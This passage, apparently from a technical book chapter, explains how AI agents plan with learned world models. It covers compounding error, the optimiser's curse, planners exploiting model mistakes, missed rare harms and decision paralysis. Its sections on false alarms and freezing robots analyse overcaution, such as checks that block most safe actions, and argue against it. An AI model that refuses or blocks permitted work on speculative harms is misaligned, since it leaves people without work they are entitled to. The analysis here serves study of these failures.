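When a model predicts quantities such as positions, its total error depends on how the physical system changes earlier errors. Suppose each prediction adds 1 centimetre of error. If earlier errors stay the same size, the total after 50 steps is 50 centimetres. If they grow by 10% at each step, as they might for a pencil balanced on its tip, the total is more than 11 metres. If they shrink by 10% at each step, as they might for a marble settling into a bowl, the total never exceeds 10 centimetres.

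Not every error matters to the plan, either. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model as a world model, to predict what text environments would return after each action. They let agents work inside the world model, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start.

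| Environment | Next step predicted exactly | Ten steps exact, if errors are independent | Real success retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 98.7% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 86.8% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 3.1% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 9.5% | 67% |

In TextWorld, the world model often predicted the next screen incorrectly, but the agents' plans still worked, probably because many of the errors were only differences in wording. WebShop was harder because the model had to generate the search results itself. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o retained nearly 100% of its success, up from 56%.

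One-step accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model supports planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model for moving between two rooms. At the longer of two horizons, planning with either of the two most accurate versions worked worse than acting at random. The version with the highest one-step accuracy was the worst of the three for planning.

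### Plans that work only in the model

A planner that compares many options has another problem, because the option that looks best often does so because of error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. That average rises to about 2 with 30 options, and it would be almost 4 with the 15,625 six-step plans on the server if the errors were independent.

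The effect is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated that with three options whose true values are 1 standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are 3 standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

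Now suppose the agent may delete any one of 30 folders. Each deletion has a true value of −10, and the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 10. Any single deletion has only a 5% chance of looking better than archiving, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the 30 will, and the highest of the 30 estimates averages about 10. An agent that considers more deletions is therefore more likely to make a bad one.

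Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. If the agent knows that deleting such folders is worth −10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between folders, it should lower an estimate of 10 to −6, four fifths of the way to that average. It would then archive the folder. The agent can make this correction only if it knows how large its errors usually are.

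The winner's curse can also mislead people who test a plan with the same model that recommended it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) examines algorithms that match refugees to places to live. Model-based evaluations reported gains of around 60% even when the true effect was zero, which is within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies.

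When a planner searches for the best plan, it may keep finding new ways to benefit from the model's mistakes. Researchers call this model exploitation. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured it on a task that required getting through a door in a wall. The planner was a common type that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that look best, generates new ones that resemble them, and repeats.

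| Rounds of planning | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The plans kept looking better in the model while getting worse in reality. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

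The model's own scores did not help identify bad plans. On the wall task, the predicted result separated good plans from bad ones about as well as random guessing. Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped in some tasks but not others, because some bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose results the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. A small separate network looks at two successive predicted states and infers the movement between them. If that differs from the planned movement, the plan receives a penalty. The check raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. It works because a robot's movement affects its next position. Deleting the only copy and deleting a spare can produce the same screen, so the check wouldn't distinguish between them.

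In theory, exploitation is almost impossible to rule out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that when policies may change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as they rank in the real world, leaving aside cases where every policy is equally good. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find such a pair, or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also derives a horizon within which a planner can meet a weaker requirement that tolerates some error.

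### Why a shorter horizon can help

Looking less far ahead gives a planner fewer chances to exploit its model. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained this as a form of overfitting. They control the horizon with the discount factor γ, since a planner that uses γ looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The task has its own discount factor, γₑ, which determines how good the plan really is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner falls short of the best policy by no more than

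(γₑ − γ)R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √( ln(2SA|Π|/δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. Π is the set of policies that would be best under at least one way the world might work.

The part before the plus sign is the loss from being short-sighted, which disappears when γ equals γₑ. The rest is the loss from trusting a model built on limited data. It grows with γ, partly because more policies could be best over a longer horizon. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so one policy is best however the world works. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a high enough γ at least 256 of them could be best. Choosing among so many with little data makes the optimiser's curse more likely. More data reduces this part of the loss, so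 the best horizon gets longer.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, with γₑ set to 0.99. They built each model from between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions, planned with different values of γ, and measured how well each plan did in the true world. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. A planner evaluated on the next 100 steps therefore did best by looking only two or three steps ahead.

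A similar pattern appeared when the simulator was accurate but the number of rollouts was limited. In a task where a rover collects rocks, the search method UCT always worked best at an intermediate depth, and that depth increased as the number of rollouts rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

These experiments did not include rare disasters that arrive much later, which a planner with a short horizon overlooks. Suppose the auditor will ask for the records 30 steps after the deletion. With γ at 0.6, the planner counts a loss of 20,000 as 0.004, so it would delete the folder even if it put the probability of another copy at zero. A planner with a short horizon can still avoid the harm if its designer counts the loss at the moment of deletion.

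### Early experiments with learned models

In 2019 and 2020, researchers tested how much planning a neural-network world model could support. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained policies on short imagined rollouts that started from states the agent had visited. Starting from these states lets the agent practise later parts of a task without imagining everything that comes before. Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization later used the same scheme to train cautious policies.

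To decide how long the rollouts should be, they worked out how far the real return could fall below the prediction. For rollouts of k steps, their limit simplifies to

2R/(1 − γ) × [ γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m ]

where ε_m is the model's error at each step and ε_π is how much the policy has changed since the agent collected its data. Longer rollouts reduce the agent's dependence on old data but add more model error. Using the model for one step improves on not using it only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π. With γ at 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if ε_m is 10% smaller, and about 70 if it is half as large. An earlier version of the formula, which assumed that the model would cope badly with new behaviour, recommended never using the model at all.

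Lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best on a simulated one-legged robot, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but led to worse policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, the predicted and real returns matched closely, so the policy didn't seem to be exploiting the model.

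In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested different versions of MuZero, a strong game-playing program that learns its own model of each game. They scored each version from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full program. A version that looked only one step ahead during training reached 46.7%. Searching further during training, but not afterwards, raised this to 90.3%. Planning at the moment of decision added only about 10 points, although it was crucial in Go and in one control task. This supports the view that an agent should do most of its simulating in advance.

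More planning after training sometimes made the program worse. With 625 simulations per move, it typically scored 4.7 points lower than with its usual 10 to 50. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised the score by only about 2 points, because the program also relied on learned estimates of how good each position was. When Hamrick and colleagues made it examine every move equally, its performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. The estimates were probably least accurate for moves the program rarely made. A planner that checks for harm could have the same problem, because a well-trained agent rarely takes harmful actions and so learns little about what follows them.

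### When an accurate model misses every harm

Developers usually judge a world model by its average accuracy, which can be almost perfect even if the model never predicts the harm that matters. On the server, a model that always predicts that another copy exists is right 999 times out of 1,000. Suppose a second model flags 90% of the folders that have no other copy, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other folders. The agent archives flagged folders and deletes the rest.

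| | Never predicts harm | Detects 90% of only copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Only copies destroyed per 100,000 folders | 100 | 10 |
| Average value per folder | −10 | 7.96 |

The less accurate model is worth almost 18 units more per folder, but training may not favour it because most training methods reward average accuracy. Putting the chance of an only copy at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 worsens a model's score on the usual measure by only about 0.002 bits per prediction, yet it reverses the agent's decision.

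A better measure gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calculates the share of each type of robot failure that a predictor identifies correctly, then averages the shares. On the server, this method would score the model that never predicts harm at 50% and the other model at 94.5%. But the measure needs enough examples of each failure. The paper leaves out one set of tasks in which the rarest types had only 6 to 16 failures, because a single failure would have moved the result by several points. A test of 1,000 random deletions would include, on average, one deletion of a file's only copy, which is far too few to estimate how many the model detects.

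Rare rules can also be lost when a language model writes the simulator as a computer program. Developers often accept such a program if it reproduces a sample of real events. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, shows that a program can pass this test while omitting a rule that the sample seldom or never triggers. On the server, a simulator that does not account for only copies has a 90.5% chance of passing a test on 100 deletions. Adding examples of the missing rule may not repair the program. In one set of experiments, the rule applied only inside a two-dimensional region. The language model failed to recover it from any of 156 samples that included it, and most often wrote a simple threshold instead.

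### Ensembles and learned values

One way to detect an unreliable prediction is to train several models and check whether their predictions differ. The models in such an ensemble start from different random settings and are often trained on different random samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. Janner and colleagues used an ensemble and picked a model at random for each imagined step, so that a policy couldn't rely on the mistakes of any one model.

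Suppose the agent has records of 1,000 deletions, one of which destroyed the only copy of a file. If each model in an ensemble trains on 1,000 records drawn at random from these, with repeats allowed, about 37% of the models will have no record of the loss in their training data. The models will probably disagree about deletion, which should make the agent cautious. But if an average of one deletion in 1,000 destroys an only copy, there is about a 37% chance that the agent's 1,000 records include no such loss, in which case every model will learn that deletion is safe. Disagreement helps to identify unfamiliar actions, but it can't reveal a rare result of a familiar action if that result is missing from the data.

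Work with ensembles has also weakened the case for very short rollouts. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues trained agents from fixed sets of past data and stopped each imagined rollout when the models in the ensemble disagreed too much. The rollouts commonly lasted 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven.

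Short rollouts did worse in their experiments because of what happens where a rollout stops. A planner usually adds a learned estimate of everything that follows, so a rollout of H steps gives

(discounted rewards for H steps) + γᴴ × (estimated value of the state reached)

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the learned estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five simulated steps and less than 0.01 after 500. Ni and colleagues found that these estimates were often much too high for actions missing from the data, so the benefit of relying on them less could outweigh the model error added by simulating more steps. The estimates also leave out harms that were missing from their training.

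Ni and colleagues chose not to penalise actions the models disagreed about. They explain why using two slot machines, where the data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a strong enough penalty for uncertainty never tries the second machine, even if it pays better. An agent without the penalty tries it and returns to the first if the second is worse. This approach is sensible for slot machines because the agent can switch back, but an agent that tries deleting a folder can't undo the deletion.

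Better world models also make longer rollouts useful. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports tests of a model that predicts a whole sequence of states at once instead of one step at a time. Policies trained with it still performed well with 31-step rollouts, while policies trained with one-step models clearly got worse as rollouts lengthened from one step to five. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer rollouts improved a robot's policy throughout the range tested, whereas a rival model's predictions had broken down by step 100. The right rollout length therefore depends on the model. Even so, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that no current remedy eliminates compounding error.

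### Replanning from real observations

An agent can stop errors from building up by carrying out one step, observing the real result and planning again from there. In one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, where a robot arm had to move a cube, the standard planner succeeded 64% of the time when it planned once and 70% when it replanned. Adding the consistency check to replanning raised the success rate to 81%. Replanning works best when the agent can notice and repair early mistakes, and it may be unable to do either after deleting the only copy of something.

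In WebShop, an agent can't correct an order after checking out. Li and colleagues tested having the agent simulate the result before each checkout and go ahead only if the world model predicted success. The table shows how often agents bought the right product, depending on how many of these checks they could make.

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
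| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Checking helped all four agents, but GPT-4o was the only one that did best with 50 checks. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and lead it into situations that the world model predicts less well.

Where possible, the agent should observe rather than predict. For example, it can search the server for another copy of the records instead of using a world model to estimate whether one exists. But it can't look up whether an auditor will want them in March, because that depends on what someone else decides later. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that language models can overestimate a plan's chance of success when they don't know what the other people or organisations involved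 will do.

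## Whether imagining more harms leads to paralysis

An agent can correctly predict a harm, have a way to prevent it, and still let it happen because it doesn't settle on a plan. Winfield, Blum and Liu ran into this problem in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), when they built a working version of the design Winfield had outlined the year before.

### A robot that couldn't choose

Their robot, A, was a small wheeled machine that had to drive to a goal. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H drove straight towards a hole 60 centimetres square, which existed only in the software. Only A could detect the hole. H steered away from anything that came close, so A could save it by getting in its way.

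Every half second, a simulator predicted what would happen to both robots over the next 10 seconds under each of about 30 moves that A could make. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could test all 30 moves in that half second. It ran on a laptop that controlled A over WiFi.

Winfield and colleagues explain A's choice with a simplified version with four moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means falling into the hole.

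| A's move | Harm to A | Harm to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the human. In the table, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, who would otherwise fall. On the real robots, a formula replaced the table. It gave each possible destination a score for being close to A's goal and, when the simulator predicted that H was in danger, a larger score for being close to H.

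A rescued H in every run. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, which headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A rescued only one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that A had time to save one robot even in the runs where it saved neither. Videos showed A setting off towards one, detecting the danger to the other, and turning round. A kept driving while the simulator ran, so slow computing didn't cause these failures. Winfield's *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) explains that A could change its decision every half second. A's successes depended partly on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same time and place, so A sometimes detected one danger first and dealt with it before the other appeared.

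An agent that keeps switching this way can lose more time the more often it chooses. Suppose A needs 3 seconds of uninterrupted driving to reach either robot, and each reversal loses all its progress. The two rescues look equally good, so small measurement errors make A equally likely to choose either one each time. If A chooses every half second, it needs six identical choices in a row, which takes 2⁶ − 1 = 63 choices on average, or about 32 seconds. If it chose every 1.5 seconds, it would need only two in a row, which takes 4.5 seconds on average. If a faster computer let it choose four times a second, it would need 12 in a row, which takes about 17 minutes on average. The real robot did better than this, probably because it sometimes got close enough to one robot for that rescue to keep looking better.

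The scoring formula may have made the problem worse. It rewarded A for moving towards anyone in danger, so a position between the two robots could score well even though it saved neither. Winfield and colleagues could have programmed A to pick one of them, but decided that such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering.

Proving that the decision rule works can miss this kind of failure. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the experiment as a program on a 5-by-5 grid and used software to check every possible sequence of events. They proved that a human in danger never fell into the hole if the robot had a safe path to that person. But their robot could reach any square in a single move, so it never had a half-finished rescue to abandon.

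### Other ways to get stuck

Besides switching between plans, an agent can deliberate for too long, veto every action, or fail to work out which consequences are relevant. These failures can look the same from outside, but they have different causes.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would a faster computer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberating too long | A car simulates a merge until the gap has closed | Yes |
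| Switching between plans | A robot turns back and forth between two people in danger | No, and it could make things worse |
| Vetoing every action | A robot in a crowd predicts a collision on every path | No |
| Failing to decide what is relevant | A robot works through thousands of side effects that don't matter | Only if the list is fairly short |

A did not deliberate long because the danger was easy to predict. The simulator assumed that H would keep going in a straight line, so one rollout per move was enough. If H had fallen into the hole only 1 time in 1,000, A would have needed about 3,000 rollouts of each move, as on the server. At 60 rollouts a second, that would take 50 seconds for one move and 25 minutes for all 30. In a typical run with one H, A reached its goal in about 15 seconds. An agent that applies the stopping rule of rational metareasoning would stop such a search early.

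### False alarms

An agent that looks for more kinds of harm also has more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it checks every proposed action for 100 different harms and cancels the action if any check flags it. Suppose also that each check wrongly flags 1% of safe actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that a safe action passes all 100 checks is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, so the agent blocks about 63% of safe actions.

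| Number of checks | Safe actions blocked if each check is wrong 1% of the time | If each is wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

An agent that checks each action for 100 possible harms will block about 5% of safe actions if each check gives a false alarm about once in 1,950 times. If the agent imagines ten times as many harms, each check must give false alarms about a tenth as often to keep the share of blocked safe actions the same.

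The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because the checks usually share a world model. If all 100 checks were wrong about exactly the same actions, the agent would block only 1% of safe actions. In a more realistic case between these two, suppose a tenth of safe actions are unfamiliar, and each check wrongly flags 10% of those and none of the rest. Each check is still wrong about only 1% of safe actions overall. The agent then blocks 10% of safe actions, including practically every unfamiliar one, so it would work smoothly only until it met something new.

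Errors that affect several actions at once have the opposite effect, because they take away the agent's alternatives. Suppose the agent has five safe actions and blocks each with a probability of 63%. If the errors for different actions are independent, it blocks all five only 10% of the time. But if the world model wrongly predicts that a disk is about to fail, every action that uses the disk will look dangerous. If every error affects all five actions in this way, the agent blocks all five 63% of the time.

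How much the agent loses from a false alarm depends on what it does instead. On the server it can archive the folder, which is worth only 4 less than a safe deletion. If the 100 checks caught every only copy but also blocked 63% of safe deletions, the agent would average 7.46 per folder. This is much less than the 9.996 it would average without false alarms, but more than it would get by archiving everything.

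Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) describes robot A's simulator as a governor that rules out some actions and leaves the robot's controller to choose among the rest. Such a governor can rule out every action. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls the result the freezing robot problem. The robot predicts where each person might walk, and the further ahead it looks, the larger the area each person might occupy. In a dense crowd, these areas cover every path, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though a safe path usually exists.

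Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would otherwise walk, so predicting each person's path more accurately does not always prevent freezing. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, but they would actually move aside a little for the robot, as people do for each other. The robot freezes because its world model leaves out the effect of its own movements on other people.

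Trautman's study of 488 runs in a busy university dining hall included a planner that predicts this cooperation. That planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, at densities approaching one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the one that predicted it. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. Trying to avoid every predicted collision therefore made the robot both less safe and less useful.

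### Deciding what is relevant

Every action has countless consequences, and an agent that tried to examine all of them would never act. *Cognitive Wheels*, a 1984 essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates the difficulty with three imaginary robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon.

The first robot pulls the wagon out of the room, and the bomb comes with it. The robot knew that the bomb was on the wagon but didn't work out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too. Its designers therefore program the second robot to deduce the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can label side effects as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things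 to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

Dennett calls this the frame problem, a term he borrowed from a narrower problem in logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, early AI programs deduced the results of an action from written statements. Besides statements about what an action changes, they needed statements about what stays the same, for example that painting a cup doesn't move it. A program with 50 actions and 1,000 properties could need almost 50,000 statements about what stays the same. Researchers have largely solved the logic problem with rules that assume everything stays the same unless there is evidence that it has changed.

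The wider problem is finding the exceptions that matter without checking all the others. One shortcut is to update only what the action is meant to change. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard would update only the cup's position, so it would be wrong about the position of a spoon that was in the cup. Dennett's first robot made this mistake with the bomb. Accurate probabilities don't solve the problem either. The second robot might know that the bomb has a 99.7% chance of staying on the wagon and still not find that fact in time among everything else it knows.

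Simulation avoids part of the difficulty. In a physics simulator, anything resting on the wagon moves with it, so one rollout shows the bomb outside the room without a separate deduction for each object. But someone must have included the bomb in the simulator, and the planner has to score its position as a harm. Language models help with both, since they can often name the important side effects of a plan without listing the trivial ones. The agent can't tell from either method when its list is complete. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". One reply is that people overlook consequences too, so a machine should also be allowed to stop early. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain where to stop.

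### Planning for the worst

A cautious designer might want the agent to assume the worst about anything it doesn't understand. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, work out what such an agent would do if it had unlimited computing power. It keeps a set of possible world models and gives each a probability, which it revises as it learns. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. The agent takes its most probable models, in order, until their probabilities add up to more than β. Calling this group M, it then chooses the policy π that achieves

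max over π of [ min over ν in M of V(π, ν) ]

where V(π, ν) is the average reward that policy π would earn if model ν were true. The agent judges each policy by the model in which it does worst.

Suppose the agent on the server is 90% sure of a model in which 1 folder in 10,000 is an only copy, and gives the other 10% to a model in which 1 in 1,000 is. Deleting is worth 8 in the first model and −10 in the second, while archiving is worth 6. An agent that averages over both models values deleting at 6.2, so it deletes the folder. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to include both models, so it values deleting at −10 and archives. With β at 0.8, it considers only the first model and deletes.

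This agent is less extreme than a planner that prepares for the worst possible event, because it averages over chance events within each model and ignores the least likely models. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett (2003), who found in experiments that full worst-case planning did more harm than good.

Even moderate pessimism discourages an agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible, so an agent that sees potential disaster in every action hands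 over the decision instead of freezing.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of it deferring falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any event in a class the designers choose in advance, the designers can set β high enough that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause the event. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The results assume that the true world is among the agent's models. The safety guarantee doesn't apply to an event that has already happened, so if the mentor once destroyed an only copy, the guarantee would no longer cover that kind of loss. A real agent could only approximate the method, because the full calculation is intractable.

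### The risks of doing nothing

Refusing to act can also cause harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) raises this objection to the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. In its strong form, the principle requires regulators to restrict an activity that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive. Sunstein argues that this gives regulators no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but patients also die while they wait for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

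Sunstein suggests that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people notice only some risks. They worry more about losing what they have than about missing an improvement, and they tend to assume that nature is safe if left alone. An agent could have the same bias if its designer listed the harms its actions might cause but not the harms it might fail to prevent.

Suppose the server is nearly full, and archiving is unavailable. If the agent does nothing, there is a 1 in 500 chance that the disk will fill overnight and stop the company from taking orders, a loss of 15,000 units. Doing nothing is worth −30 on average, while deleting the folder is worth −10. A rule against any action that risks a serious loss forbids the deletion, and would also forbid doing nothing if the agent counted that as an action. An agent that simulates only the deletion will compare −10 with an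 assumed value of 0 for doing nothing, and wrongly choose to do nothing.

A planner can reply to Sunstein's objection by simulating inaction along with its other options, weighing each harm by its probability, and choosing the option with the best average outcome. Winfield's robot already simulated standing still as one of its moves, and gave it a score of 10 for harm to the human. Sunstein does not object to weaker forms of precaution that work this way, and he praises European Commission guidelines that call for examining the costs and benefits of both action and inaction.

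Averaging also removes the worst form of the false-alarm problem, in which one doubtful warning is enough to stop an action. On the server, the agent would cancel a deletion only if the warning raised the chance of deleting an only copy to more than 1 in 5,000.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

An agent that averages over possible outcomes can also be paralyzed by a harm so large that it dominates the decision however unlikely it is. Suppose a language model, prompted for risks, outputs a story in which deleting the folder eventually leads to a loss of 10 quadrillion units, and the agent gives the story a probability of 1 in a trillion. The story then adds 10,000 units to the expected loss from deleting, when deleting and archiving normally differ by only 16. The agent can't check the probability by simulation, because it would need about 3 trillion rollouts for a good chance of seeing the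 event once.

Someone could tell a similar story about archiving the folder or leaving it alone. The agent's choice would then depend on which of several made-up probabilities was slightly larger. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, because a stranger could take someone's money by threatening an enormous but very unlikely harm.

Designers could cap the loss that the agent assigns to any outcome. With a cap of 1 million units, the story would add only a millionth of a unit to the expected loss. But the agent would then treat losing 1 million units and losing 1 billion as equally bad, so it would choose a risk of losing 1 billion over a slightly higher risk of losing 1 million.

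Designers could instead have the agent ignore any harm with a less than 1 in a million chance of happening. This fails when many small risks add up. If copies of the agent took 10 million actions, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of disaster, they would ignore the risk every time and cause about five disasters. The result also depends on how the designer divides up the harms. The agent would consider a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing data, but would ignore it if the designer split it into 100 separate causes, each with a 1 in 10 million chance.

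A more practical approach is to count a harm only if there is some evidence for it. Sunstein notes that even supporters of strong precaution require a possible risk to have some scientific plausibility. An agent could require a record of something similar, or a chain of causes it can check step by step. The story about the folder would fail this test, while the possibility that only one copy exists would pass. A real danger with no precedent and no known mechanism would also fail, so the agent gives up some protection in exchange for being able to act. Unlikely harms still count if there is evidence for them. Sunstein says a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves serious attention.

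### Remedies

Deadlines help an agent that deliberates too long, if it has an acceptable action ready when time runs out. SafePred limits the number of attempts but doesn't specify a fallback action. A deadline also doesn't stop an agent from switching repeatedly between actions. Winfield's robot made every decision within half a second and still dithered, because nothing limited how often it could change its decision.

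The earlier robot needed some commitment to its chosen plan. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) added a rule to a later design for humanoid robots, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. To prevent needless switching when scores are nearly equal, the robot's ethical layer enforces the best option only if its score beats the next best by at least 0.2. The robot protected one stand-in human in their tests, but they never gave it two to protect. If two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would lead by 0.2, so the layer wouldn't enforce either.

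Comparing each new plan with the current one would work better. The robot would start with either rescue and switch only if another plan became better by a clear margin. In the coin-toss example, this would cut the average time to reach someone from 32 seconds to 3. The margin has to be small enough that the robot still responds to a new and greater danger.

An agent can remember which plan it chose, and it should still update its predictions from new observations. In the 2014 experiment, each round of simulation started from the robots' real positions, with no memory of the previous round. The new measurements made A reliable with one H, because they corrected the prediction errors that arose when H didn't drive in a perfectly straight line. With two Hs, the lack of memory let A abandon a rescue it had begun.

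Requiring several alarms before cancelling an action can reduce false alarms, but may let real harms through. If the agent with 100 independent checks cancelled an action only after three alarms, it would block 8% of safe actions instead of 63%. But each check looks for a different harm, so a real danger might set off only one of them. It is safer to repeat any check that raises an alarm and cancel the action only if the alarm recurs. If a safe action has a 1% chance of failing a given check each time, it fails that check twice in a row only 1 time in 10,000, and the agent blocks just 1% of safe actions. However, a check that detects 90% of real harms would detect only 81% of them twice in a row. Repeating a check is useless if it makes the same mistake each time, as it will if the world model is wrong.

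The agent can also start with a step it can undo. Archiving the folder frees some of the space immediately and leaves time to find out whether another copy exists. The agent doesn't have to predict every harm, as long as it can reverse the step after finding one, but it does have to know which steps are reversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe earlier work in which an agent learns this from the order of events. If one situation always comes before another, the agent infers that it can't return from the second to the first. Some steps only look reversible. An agent that archives confidential records on an outside service can delete them later, but can't undo a leak. And where delay is dangerous, as on a motorway, there may be no reversible step.

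The agent can also ask a person. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that risks catastrophe at every step and tries to avoid it throughout. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

The agent does better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. Then the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero over time. In the method described in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has asked about before, and asks the mentor otherwise.

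It can be safer for the agent to ask a mentor what they would do than to ask them to approve a plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might not recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never carry out such a series themselves. In both theories, the mentor chooses the action.

Asking also takes people's time, so it works badly when there are many false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 safe actions a day and asks about each one that its checks flag. If each question takes half a minute to answer, someone has to spend more than five hours a day answering when the checks flag 63% of the actions, but only five minutes when they flag 1%. On the server, archiving the folder is still better than waiting for its owner to reply. A robot with a few seconds to save one of two people can't ask, so someone has to decide beforehand how it should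 choose.

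## What simulation has done for language-model agents

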